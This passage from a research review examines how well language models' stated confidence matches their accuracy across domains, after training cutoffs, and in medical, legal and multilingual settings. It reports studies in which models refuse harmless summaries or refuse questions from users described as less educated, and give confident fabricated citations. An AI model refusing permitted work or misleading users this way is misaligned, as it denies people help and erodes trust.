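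Zhang and colleagues describe transfer as poor in the other direction too, but their figures suggest otherwise. They trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on factual questions and tested its calibration on mathematics:

| Mathematics test | No calibration training | Trained on mathematics | Trained on factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.155 | 0.158 | 0.114 |
| AMC | 0.383 | 0.131 | 0.103 |
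| AIME 2024 | 0.739 | 0.291 | 0.286 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.807 | 0.311 | 0.322 |
| AIME 2026 | 0.813 | 0.348 | 0.334 |

Training on facts worked about as well as training on mathematics itself, possibly because the untrained model got fewer than one in six questions right on each of the factual tests. Practice on such questions would teach a model to state low confidence, which also suits hard competition problems. The result comes from one small model, and the researchers did not test this explanation.

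One remedy is to adapt the model to the new questions without an answer key. The model answers each question 32 times, and training moves its stated confidence toward the share of attempts that gave the same answer. This cut an 8B model's error on Natural Questions from 0.730 to 0.290. But because the method uses agreement as a proxy for correctness, it would also train the model to state high confidence in any mistake it makes consistently.

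### Changes of language and subject

A developer can also learn a correction to a model's confidence from practice questions, without changing the model. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, had models answer each practice question twice and recorded whether the two answers agreed. They used these records either to rescale the average token probability of a response or to train a new score on the model's internal activity and then rescale that score.

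The researchers tested nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters on questions from the same set as the practice questions, then on questions from a different set. The mathematics sets were GSM8K and PolyMath, and the factual sets were SciQ, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The table gives average calibration errors.

| Confidence score | Mathematics, same set → different set | Facts, same set → different set |
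|---|---|---|
| Token probability, uncorrected | 0.102 → 0.101 | 0.293 → 0.290 |
| Token probability, rescaled | 0.045 → 0.140 | 0.094 → 0.180 |
| New score from internal activity | 0.046 → 0.095 | 0.119 → 0.157 |

The first row hardly changes because it uses no practice questions. Rescaling, in the second row, more than halved the error on mathematics when the practice questions matched the test questions, but left it higher than with no correction when they didn't. The new score held up better, although its error on mathematics still doubled.

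Zollo and colleagues also changed the language, for example by training on Romance languages and testing on others. The new score's error was 0.076, compared with 0.135 for uncorrected token probability. All the problems came from the same multilingual collection, so the task stayed the same.

Their method's mathematical guarantee covers agreement between answers, not correctness, and it no longer holds when the new questions come from a different source. Examples from the new source can help. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes earlier work by Kamath and colleagues, whose program for predicting a model's errors improved when its training included known out-of-domain questions.

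### Where calibration held up

Models' confidence has been most reliable on multiple-choice exams. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) tested models on Brazilian university entrance exams. More than 90% of their high-confidence answers were right, and accuracy fell steadily as they reported more uncertainty. Wu and colleagues, who built the BAS measure, found calibration errors near zero for large models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but severe overconfidence on harder tests that required specific facts.

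Exam questions draw on material that textbooks repeat, and strong models get most of them right, so high confidence is usually justified. A model's good record on medical exams is therefore weak evidence that its confidence would be reliable on a question about an obscure drug interaction.

These transfer tests can show that a confidence score fails on new questions, but not how much of the failure comes from novelty. SimpleQA is both different from mathematics and much harder for these models, and the hard-easy effect would make them overconfident on hard questions even if the questions were familiar.

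### A chess game with a hidden target

*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested models on a version of chess that Joshi had designed, so the task was unfamiliar to them. Only 1 of 62 high-confidence captures was correct.

Both players can see every piece. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece, which is the king at first. From the fourth turn, each player may secretly transfer royal status to another piece, and may do so again 15 moves after each transfer. On every turn, the model being tested had to choose a move and give a probability for each square where the opponent's royal piece might be.

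Joshi counted a capture as high-confidence if the model had assigned that square a probability of at least 50%, and as correct if the piece on it was royal. The quality of the chess move didn't matter, so taking an undefended queen would count as an error if the queen was not royal. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 22 high-confidence captures in a first batch of games, none of them correct, and 40 in a second, one of them correct.

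The counting method makes the result look worse. Capturing the royal piece ends the game, so the model can make several wrong captures in a game but only one correct capture. Pieces that are easy to capture are also less likely to be royal. The model also often captured for other reasons. Among 91 captures where it had listed at least two squares, 74% were on a square it had not listed.

The model was still overconfident when Joshi scored its predictions on every turn after the opening, whether or not it captured anything. Those predictions were worse than giving every remaining piece an equal chance. No method he tried reliably beat equal chances against this opponent, including a program with full access to the game's internal state, so the model couldn't have been expected to find the piece. But with ten pieces left, it should have given each about 10%, and it often gave one of them more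 than half.

Other models did better, though the samples were very small. At the same level of confidence, GPT-5 mini was correct on 2 of 14 captures, Gemini 3 Flash on 7 of 24, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 4 of 8, the rate that a stated confidence of 50% should produce. Another benchmark had ranked Flash-Lite as the worst calibrated of 15 models, so the figure of 1 in 62 mainly reflects one weak model. Joshi did not run a similar guessing task in a familiar game, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the novelty mattered.

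When Joshi gave Flash-Lite single positions, 89% of its replies contained a valid move and a valid set of probabilities, but in full games only 61% did. Test results can therefore be misleading when the test differs from the setting in which people will use the model.

### Events after the training data ends

Events after a model's cutoff, the date its training data ends, allow a cleaner test of novelty because different models have different cutoffs. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) asked models to forecast events on both sides of their cutoffs and, for the earlier events, to act as if they did not know the outcome. GPT-5.1's Brier score, where higher is worse, rose by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 at its cutoff in January 2025. The models averaged 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. Human forecasters found the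 two groups about equally hard, scoring 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones.

The earlier scores were good because many of the outcomes were in the models' training data, so a test on past events would have greatly overstated the models' skill. Question difficulty can't explain a jump that comes at a different date for each model. The later score may not reflect overconfidence, because a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25, and a model that gave cautious probabilities without information about the outcomes would do about as badly.

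The training cutoff matters less when the events are obscure. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models whether particular scientific advances would happen by a given date. GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time on advances before its cutoff and 49% on later ones. Always answering "no" would have scored 57%. Searching the web for information from before the cutoff improved the forecasts, which suggests that the models had not learned much of what was published before then.

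Some models decline most questions about events after their training cutoff, and others answer them anyway. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found refusal rates from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This range probably reflects differences in post-training, since none of the models could have known the answers.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared questions about later events with questions about rare subjects in one small model. The last column shows the average log-probability per token, converted to a probability.

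| Questions | Number | Right | Declined | Wrong | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the cutoff | 143 | 62% | 0% | 38% | 89% |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 153 | 33% | 0% | 67% | 86% |
| After the cutoff | 488 | 19% | 30% | 50% | 87% |

Token probability barely changed while accuracy fell from 62% to 19%. This is partly because the model also gave high probability to the words in its refusals, which count toward the last row. The model declined to answer almost a third of the questions about later events but none of those about obscure subjects, two-thirds of which it got wrong. The cutoff is also approximate. The model answered 42% of the later science questions correctly, apparently because post-training had taught it recent facts about a few companies, such as OpenAI and SpaceX.

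### Later events with web search

Search solves much of the problem if the model uses it. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, since updated with tests from August 2026) gave four models 288 questions whose answers had changed after their cutoffs and let them search up to twice. The models searched on 88% to 94% of the questions and got 61% to 71% of all the questions right. Every answer they gave without searching was wrong.

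Kale also tested 783 older facts that the models could have learned in training. Search raised accuracy but worsened calibration. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, while its calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.17. Overconfidence, which Kale blames, can't fully explain the higher error. GPT-5 got only 9% of answers wrong, so its calibration error would have been 0.09 even if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer. Either it was also underconfident about many right answers, or the accuracy and calibration figures cover different questions.

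*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) reports better results on 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna judged 56% of claims about these facts correctly, not much better than guessing. With search, it judged 97.5% correctly. These figures exclude claims it declined to judge. The prompts also gave the current date, which may have helped, since a model needs the date to work out how old its knowledge is.

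The remaining errors often came from shallow searches. In 54% of its searches, Luna answered from the short extracts in the results without opening a page. When Walters and colleagues gave Luna and six other model set-ups the same fixed search results, 6.4% of answers were out of date if the model had opened no page, against 1.3% if it had opened a page and cited it. On questions about athletes who had changed clubs, the open models' rates were 20.2% and 2.1%.

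### Familiar questions with new answers

Some evidence suggests that a model may recognise when a question is beyond its knowledge. In Wagner's experiment with invented countries, a small model's output confidence fell at the made-up names. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined nearly every question about events after its cutoff, and the models in Kale's study usually searched when a question contained a phrase such as "as of now".

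In each of these cases, the question contains a clue, such as an odd name or a reference to the present. The harder case is a question that looks familiar but has a new answer. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether it was accurate that Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. He had been, but Enrique Lores had become CEO on 1 March. Luna searched once, opened no page, replied that the claim was accurate and cited an outdated article on PayPal's own website.

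The company, the man and the link between them all appeared in text from before the cutoff, so a signal that detects unfamiliar names would not flag the question. The same confident "yes" would have been correct a year earlier. A model tends to have learned little about a rare name, but it can have learned an outdated fact very well.

A model that knows the date can still allow for change. Its confidence should be

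P(right) = P(it learned the fact correctly) × P(the fact has not changed since).

Suppose that one in eight chief executives leaves each year, and that the model is 99% sure who held a post at its cutoff. Its confidence that the same person still holds the post should be 93% after six months, 87% after one year and 76% after two. Lowering its confidence this way would improve its calibration on questions about chief executives, but the model still couldn't tell which ones have left, because the reduction is the same for all of them. To find that out, it has to look it up and open the page.

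## Whether confident errors cluster where users most need reliability

Anyone can check who runs PayPal in a minute or two, but a patient would find it much harder to check an answer about a rare drug interaction, and a mistake there could do far more harm. If a model's confident errors fall mostly on questions like the one about drugs, its average accuracy will overstate its reliability for the people who depend on it most.

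### Four meanings of need

A user might especially need a reliable answer for any of four reasons, and each suggests a different comparison.

| Why reliability matters | Comparison that would show clustering |
|---|---|
| A mistake is costly | Drug doses against film trivia of the same difficulty |
| The user can't check the answer | Questions whose answers are hard to look up against questions whose answers are easy to look up |
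| The question is hard or obscure | Specialist exam questions against standard ones |
| Models serve the user's group less well | The same kind of question from, or about, different groups |

Confident errors cluster on high-stakes questions if the error rate among confident answers is higher there than on low-stakes questions. A larger number of errors is not enough to show this. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 hard questions wrong and 5 of 100 easy ones. It is confident in 60 of its hard answers, 3 of which are wrong, and in all of its easy answers. It makes eight times as many errors on the hard questions, but a user who believes only its confident answers runs the same 5% risk of error on both sets.

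The four reasons often overlap. A question about a rare disease may be hard, harmful to get wrong and impossible for the patient to check, so a study that compares questions by one of these traits may be measuring the effect of another.

### A calibrated model that fails on a tenth of its answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence. Users can easily check 900 of them, and they catch 80% of the errors in that group. The other 100 are hard to check, and users catch only 10% of the errors in those.

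| | Easy to check | Hard to check | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 45% | 90% |
| Errors that users catch | 36 | 5.5 | 41.5 |
| Errors that users believe | 9 | 49.5 | 58.5 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, since 90% of its answers at 90% confidence are right. But it is right less than half the time on answers that are hard to check. Those answers are a tenth of the total but account for about 85% of the errors that users believe (49.5 of 58.5).

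Users would have trouble learning from experience that the model is less reliable on hard questions. Its true error rate is 11 times as high on hard questions as on easy ones, but users notice mistakes in 5.5% of the hard answers and 4% of the easy ones, so the model seems almost equally reliable on both.

### Hard and obscure questions

The clearest evidence of clustering comes from comparing standard questions with specialist ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on 500 questions from each of three medical sets. The paper measured the model's confidence as the gap in probability between its top two answer options, and also measured how much its accuracy changed when it received documents from a search.

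| Question set | Accuracy without documents | AUROC of confidence | Change with documents (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, US medical licensing exam | 72.2% | 0.781 | +2.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, health and biology | 80.8% | 0.891 | −1.4 |
| MedXpertQA, specialist questions with ten options | 14.8% | 0.506 | +11.2 |

On the specialist questions, confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, so accepting only the confident answers would have left an error rate of roughly 85%, about the same as accepting them all. On MedQA, the overall error rate was 28%, and accepting only the confident answers would have lowered it.

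Some products search for documents only when the model seems unsure. On the specialist questions, documents corrected 66 wrong answers and made 13 correct ones wrong. The model's confidence was not a useful guide to which questions needed documents, so the best policy was to search every time.

She and colleagues repeated the test with five newer and much larger models, using stated confidence and 200 questions from each set.

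| Model | MedQA: accuracy | MedQA: AUROC | MedXpertQA: accuracy | MedXpertQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 0.869 | 57.5% | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.842 | 45.0% | 0.538 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 0.542 | 41.0% | 0.408 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 0.815 | 31.0% | 0.532 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 0.461 | 30.5% | 0.493 |

Three models' confidence was useful on the standard exam but lost most of its usefulness on the specialist questions. DeepSeek's and Kimi's confidence was of little use even on the standard exam, although DeepSeek's MedQA figure rests on only eight wrong answers. The specialist figures are also uncertain. Qwen2.5-32B's AUROC was 0.51 on 500 specialist questions but 0.39 when She and colleagues tested it on 200.

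A leading model can make a similar misjudgment on research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to resolve 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. It resolved nine, or 10.3%, but on average estimated its chance of success at 61.7%. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas a constant estimate of 10% would have scored 0.09. Overconfidence about solving a problem does less harm than confidence in a false answer if a computer can check the proof, and even extremely hard problems can have answers that are easy to verify.

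*The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 99.9% confidence on both school science questions and trivia, but got 92% of the science questions and 60% of the trivia questions right. With an average that high, at most 1% of its answers can have had confidence below 90%, so about 8% of its confident science answers were wrong, compared with about 40% of its confident trivia answers. However, the study's data look unreliable. Kimi K2 scored 6.6% on a task with four options, where guessing would score 25%. The confidence figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 have an average of 86 and a standard deviation of 41 points, but the largest standard deviation possible with that average on a scale from 0 to 100 is 35.

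Confident errors don't necessarily cluster on hard questions, because a model's confidence can fall along with its accuracy. But a model that is calibrated overall can still be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect.

### Costly mistakes in medicine

Medical studies measure confident errors where mistakes can cause serious harm, but they rarely compare them with errors on equally hard questions where mistakes matter little. They can show that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its medical answers are correct, but not that higher stakes make it a worse guide. There is also no obvious reason why higher stakes alone would. A model learns a drug dose and a film's release date in the same way, and it is more likely to be confidently wrong about the dose mainly when few texts state it.

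*Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* gives enough detail to calculate the error rate among confident answers. Four models answered 237 exam questions, and the study counts a confidence score of 8 or more as high.

| Model | Errors among all answers | Answers with high confidence | Errors among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sider Fusion | 36% | 222 | 34% |
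| GPT-4o | 30% | 232 | 29% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15% | 232 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 14% | 234 | 13% |

A nurse who accepted only GPT-4o's confident answers would have avoided just 4 of its 71 errors. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, 12 older models averaged 76.1% confidence when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. The better models in that study tended to be less confident. GPT-4o got 74% of the questions right and averaged 63% confidence, while GPT-3.5 got 49% right and averaged 82% confidence.

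In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They then measured the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly with a stated confidence above 80%.

| Model | Confident errors, before → after | Average stated confidence, before → after |
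|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3% → 19% | 81% → 69% |
| GPT-4o | 18% → 43% | 91% → 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% → 42% | 90% → 87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% → 83% | 91% → 97% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% → 76% | 99% → 100% |

GPT-5 responded somewhat to the missing answer, lowering its confidence by 12 points, but it still chose a wrong option 81% of the time. The wording of the new option may partly explain this. The researchers removed no details from the cases, so a model could reasonably judge that the information was sufficient and that the listed options were wrong. Even so, it should not have been confident in one of those options.

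In a second test, Tahermazandarani and colleagues left the correct option in place and warned the models that the case might be incomplete. Accuracy hardly changed, and the researchers saw no meaningful fall in confidence, but the strongest warning cut GPT-4o mini's confident errors from 25% to 16%.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured how often ten models repeated mistakes that doctors had already confirmed. They also measured how often each model judged its own work to be correct. For instance, they asked a model to write an example of a concept, then asked it whether the example was valid.

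Models that approved more of their own work also repeated more of the known mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on a medical exam. On a consistency score from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), a rise of 0.1 went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. This held only across models, and within a single model, consistency on a medical topic did not predict mistakes on that topic. The result is a reason not to choose a medical model on the basis of its self-agreement. But the study covered ten models and did not measure stated confidence, so it is weak evidence about whether confident errors cluster where users most need reliability.

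### Costly mistakes in law

Lawyers face a problem like the missing exam option when they need a case to support an argument and none on the list is suitable. Demir (2026) tested this in *Commit or Abstain?* with 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model must choose which of five statements describes what that case decided. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case. The model could also choose a sixth option, that none of the statements applied.

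When no statement was correct, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose one 38% of the time and GPT-4o mini 86%. These models were not asked how confident they were, so the results don't show how many of the wrong choices would have passed a confidence threshold. For one passage, all six general-purpose models chose the same wrong statement, so a lawyer could not have caught the error by comparing their answers.

Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, was more cautious. It chose a wrong statement in 30% of the passages that had no right one. But it also rejected 26% of the correct statements, compared with fewer than 8% for each general-purpose model. Demir compares such policies with the score

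cost = k × wrong citations + needless reviews,

where k is how many times worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check. A wrong citation can lead to a fine, while a needless check costs a lawyer some time, so k should be well above 1. Nobody has measured it for legal research.

Demir cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone cited a real source for a claim it did not support. But these counts don't give an error rate, because the tracker doesn't include the times when lawyers used AI and the citation was correct.

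### Answers that users can't easily check

Most people find it hard to judge a citation to a little-known law. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three free models which article of a law covers a given subject. Half of the 120 questions were about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which many websites discuss. The other half were about Saudi Arabia's newer Personal Data Protection Law. Some questions had no correct article, and the models could always answer that they were unsure or that no such article existed.

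When asked directly which article applies, the models were right 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR and 7% to 40% of the time for the Saudi law. Of 90 fabricated citations, 82 concerned the Saudi law. Across both laws, the models stated at least 80% confidence for 91% of the fabrications.

A rough calculation from these figures suggests that confident replies were wrong more often about the Saudi law than about the GDPR. The models gave at least 74 fabrications about the Saudi law with a confidence of 80% or more, and about 60 correct replies. Even if every correct reply was that confident, more than half of the confident replies were wrong. For the GDPR, the share of confident replies that were wrong was probably no higher than about 10%, because the models made only about 18 errors of any kind in some 190 replies.

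The language of the question made little difference. Asking in English instead of Arabic would not have helped a compliance officer in Riyadh, because the models had not learned the law well enough.

Of the wrong citations on Saudi questions that had an answer, 40% were within three articles of the right one, so they also looked plausible to anyone who did not know the text. But the official text is public, and a simple program could check each cited article against it. Alrajeh's results are therefore stronger evidence that confident errors cluster on an obscure law than that they cluster on answers users can't check. To separate the two, a study would need to record what real users could verify.

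Other legal studies suggest the same pattern, but they don't separate confident errors from other errors. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) found that two models answered more than two-thirds of its questions about Islamic law incorrectly, and warned that people without legal training may trust the models' authoritative tone. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) tested four older models on 5,000 US federal cases from each level of court. The models made things up most often about cases from trial courts, the level that most people who go to court will face.

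### Groups that models serve less well

The broadest evidence on languages and regions comes from fact-checking. In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 5,000 claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged true or false, in 47 languages. They counted a definite verdict of true or false as confident and any hedged reply as an abstention, rather than asking the models for a confidence figure. The accuracy of the definite verdicts directly shows how safe it is to believe them.

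The models gave fewer definite verdicts on claims in Hindi and Portuguese than on claims in English, and those verdicts were up to 4.3% less accurate. The regional differences were larger. On claims about the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), definite verdicts were 6% to 12% less accurate for five of the models. GPT-4o's were 3.9% less accurate, which could be due to chance. Most of the larger models gave 22% to 28% fewer definite verdicts on these claims.

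Giving fewer verdicts reduces the number of confident errors, while lower accuracy increases it. Suppose a model gives a verdict on 50 of every 100 claims about richer countries, and 20% of those verdicts are wrong, which makes 10 confident errors. If it gives a quarter fewer verdicts on claims about the Global South, or 37.5 per 100, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 73.6%, then 26.4% of its verdicts are wrong, which still makes about 10 confident errors. The extra caution keeps the number of errors from rising, but a user who believes a particular verdict is more likely to be misled.

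The choice of model made more difference than the language. On Portuguese claims, GPT-4 gave a verdict 27% of the time and was right in 81% of those cases, so it made about 5 confident errors per 100 claims. Llama 2 7B gave a verdict 82% of the time and was right in 63% of those cases, so it made about 30 per 100. In November 2024, the small models cost less than $0.10 per 1,000 claims and GPT-4o cost $2.22. Qazi and colleagues worry that organisations with little money will use the models that are most often confidently wrong.

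All nine models are now old. The share of true claims may also have differed between languages, because some had too few true claims for an even split. The regional comparison avoids this problem by using equal numbers of true and false claims. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), which used 61,500 claims in 30 languages, also found that models are worse at checking facts in less-represented languages.

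A model may also answer the same question less accurately for some users than for others. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography of an imaginary user before each multiple-choice question. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. The drop was largest when it described a user who was both.

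Some of the lost accuracy came from refusals, which are not confident errors. Claude refused almost 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In one reply, it said the subject seemed outside the user's experience of life in a small village. GPT-4 almost never refused, so its drop came from wrong answers, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues did not measure how confident it was in them. They also warn that their biographies were exaggerated, which may have enlarged the effect.

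### The questions people choose to ask

Benchmarks can miss clustering because their questions are not a sample of what people ask. People seldom ask for facts they already know, and they may look up easy facts themselves. In the 1,000-answer example, if users asked the model all 100 hard questions but only 100 of the 900 easy ones, its answers at 90% confidence would be right only 70% of the time.

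*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions in English, and cautions that its results may not hold in other languages, other fields or longer conversations. *LexRubric* (2026), a test of Chinese legal tasks, found that most strong models score higher on exam questions than on requests for legal advice, which contain longer and more varied descriptions of the user's situation.

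Users' own mistakes also affect what they ask. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that people without lawyers often describe their cases in everyday language and rely on popular misconceptions about the law. It argues that a model may accept these misconceptions and build on them. A user who already holds the misconception is unlikely to catch the error.

Users may instead turn to language models mostly for answers they can check. A programmer can run the code, and an expert can see what is wrong with a draft. If most questions come from such people, a benchmark could overstate the harm from confident errors.

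### Calibration within groups

One remedy is to require that a model's confidence be accurate within each group of questions or users, as well as on average. Computer scientists call this multicalibration. For a list of groups G and a small tolerance α, it requires that

|P(right, given confidence c and group g) − c| ≤ α

for every group g in G and every confidence level c. The groups can overlap, so a question can count as medical, obscure and Portuguese at once.

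A developer can work toward this in steps:

1. Collect answers whose correctness is known, and sort them by group and confidence level.
2. Find a group and level where accuracy differs from confidence by more than α.
3. Change the confidence of those answers to match their accuracy.
4. Repeat until no such group and level remain.

In the 1,000-answer example, this would raise confidence to 95% for answers that are easy to check and lower it to 45% for the rest, so users would know which answers to doubt.

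Measuring accuracy at each confidence level for separate groups of users takes a lot of data. A developer needs about 385 graded answers to measure an accuracy near 50% to within 5 percentage points. Doing this for 20 separate groups at ten confidence levels takes about 77,000 answers. The number of groups also grows quickly when traits are combined, since ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 types of user.

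The method also protects only the groups on its list. A developer who checked Alrajeh's models separately in Arabic and English would have found similar accuracy in both and missed the much larger gap between the two laws. Even a developer who checked each law might have missed a narrower problem. The models fabricated an article most often, in six of nine replies, when asked which part of the Saudi law set a deadline that appears only in separate regulations.

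Requiring calibration in every possible group is impractical because the set of all wrong answers is itself a group, with an accuracy of zero. Only a model that gave every wrong answer 0% confidence and every right answer 100% could meet the requirement. Developers therefore have to choose from the groups that someone has thought of or that a program can find in the recorded data.

### How a threshold can widen the gap

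Discarding a model's low-confidence answers usually raises average accuracy, but it can leave some groups further behind. This can happen when the model's confidence helps predict which answers are correct for one group but not for another.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong before the threshold | 80 / 20 | 60 / 40 |
| Right / wrong after the threshold | 72 / 8 | 48 / 32 |
| Accuracy before → after | 80% → 90% | 60% → 60% |

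With the threshold, overall accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, but all of the gain goes to the first group. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 90% while the second group's stays at 60%, so the gap grows from 20 points to 30. Response counts don't reveal this difference, because the model gives 80 answers to each group.

The medical results from She and colleagues have the features that produce this effect. A confidence threshold would help Qwen2.5-32B on licensing questions, where its confidence was informative, but would do almost nothing on specialist questions, where the model was already much less accurate. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose AUROC on specialist questions was 0.408, a threshold could reduce accuracy.

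Calibration within groups would prevent the misleading confidence, but it would not serve the groups equally well. In the 1,000-answer example, the hard-to-check answers would carry 45% confidence, so none would pass a 90% threshold. Users who depend on those answers would no longer receive confident errors, but they would have no accepted answers to use. To serve them better, a developer would have to improve the answers or give these users another source.

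### A study that would measure clustering directly

A direct test would follow real questions from the moment a user asks them:

1. Draw a sample of questions from actual use, with the users' consent, and include extra questions from rare groups.
2. Before showing the answer, ask each user how much harm a mistake would do and how they could check it. Record the language, the subject and any personal details the user agrees to share.
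3. Record the model's answer and its confidence, and fix the threshold for a confident answer in advance.
4. Have at least two experts grade every answer, including those that look right, without seeing the confidence or the user's group.
5. Compare the error rate among confident answers across the four kinds of need. Match the questions on difficulty when testing the effects of cost, checking and group.
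6. Ask users later which answers they believed, to find out which errors they missed.

The matching in step 5 matters because questions where errors do serious harm may also be obscure. Without it, a high error rate on drug questions might only show that the sample contained many rare drugs.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%, the study would need about 680 confident answers from each of the two groups it compares. If one group asked a tenth of all questions and received confident answers to 60% of them, a purely random sample would need more than 11,000 questions, so the first step adds extra questions from rare groups. Experts would have to grade many of the answers by hand, and the hardest to grade would be those that users could not check.

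## Whether a reader can tell a confident error from a correct answer

A confident error does little harm if the reader notices it. Someone who lives in Saskatchewan will notice if a model says the capital is Saskatoon. But people mostly ask models about things they don't know, so they have to judge an answer by its length, wording or expressed confidence.

### An audit of Apple's on-device model

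Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, looked for such signs in the answers of Apple's small on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters and which other developers can use in their apps. An app typically shows the model's output without a larger model or human reviewer checking it for mistakes.

The researchers gave the model about 2,900 factual questions from TriviaQA and a multilingual exam set. They also gave it 110 questions with false premises, 150 answerable questions for comparison, and 310 harmless texts to summarize. Three open models of similar size did the same tasks. An answer counted as confident if it came with a stated confidence of at least 80%.

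| Measure | Apple's model | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of stated confidence, factual questions | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Confident errors among all factual answers | 68% | 66% | 36% | 54% |
| False-premise questions answered confidently | 69% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| Harmless texts it refused to summarize | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
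| Summaries that the text supported | 86% | 81% | 74% | 68% |

Apple's model stated an average confidence of 98.8% on the factual questions, with almost no difference between right and wrong answers. The other three models' confidence was no more informative. Unlike the others, Apple's model answered most of the false-premise questions and refused many harmless summaries. It declined only about 1 of the 150 answerable questions, so it was not cautious about questions in general. Apple offers developers a more permissive setting for tasks such as summarizing, but switching it on hardly changed how often the model refused.

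The error rates may be somewhat too high because the program that graded factual answers marked a correct answer wrong if, after minor tidying, it didn't match the answer key. The researchers also did not record which version of the model they tested, and Apple may have changed it since.

### No visible sign of error

Pandey and colleagues took 3,019 short answers that Apple's model gave with high confidence. Of these, 858 were right and 2,161, or 72%, were wrong. They measured 15 features that a user could see in a single answer, including its length, readability, hedging words, specific details and stated confidence. They then trained a classifier to predict from these features whether the answer was right.

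The classifier's AUROC was 0.55, and a more flexible classifier reached 0.57. The researchers call this equivalent to chance, meaning below 0.60, the lowest score they thought could be useful. They also write that the errors of Apple's model were the hardest to detect, but their figure for Gemma is slightly lower, at 0.54. Llama's was 0.59 and Ministral's 0.64.

Short answers leave little room for visible differences, since a two-word answer contains no argument and usually no hedge. Errors in marking would also blur any difference, because some answers marked wrong may have been right. The classifier's features also leave out the answer's meaning. A reader who knows the subject or checks the answer has evidence that the classifier did not. The study included no human readers.

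### Sampling five answers

The researchers found a remedy that needs no access to the inside of the model. An app asks the same question five times and withholds the answer if the five replies disagree too much. On 76 false-premise questions, this cut the share answered confidently from 75% to 3%, or from 57 questions to 2. On 103 factual questions, the reported percentages correspond to these counts:

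| | One answer | Five answers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 44 | 24 |
| Wrong answers given | 59 | 5 |
| Questions left unanswered | 0 | 74 |

Accuracy among the answers given rose from 43% to 83%, but the app would answer only 28% of the questions and would withhold 20 of the 44 right answers. Some of the improvement on false premises comes from answering less, but withholding answers at random at the same rate would have left about 16 confident answers to false premises instead of 2. A developer can loosen the rule to get more answers, but errors will also increase. Generating five replies also takes about five times the computation, which drains a phone's battery.

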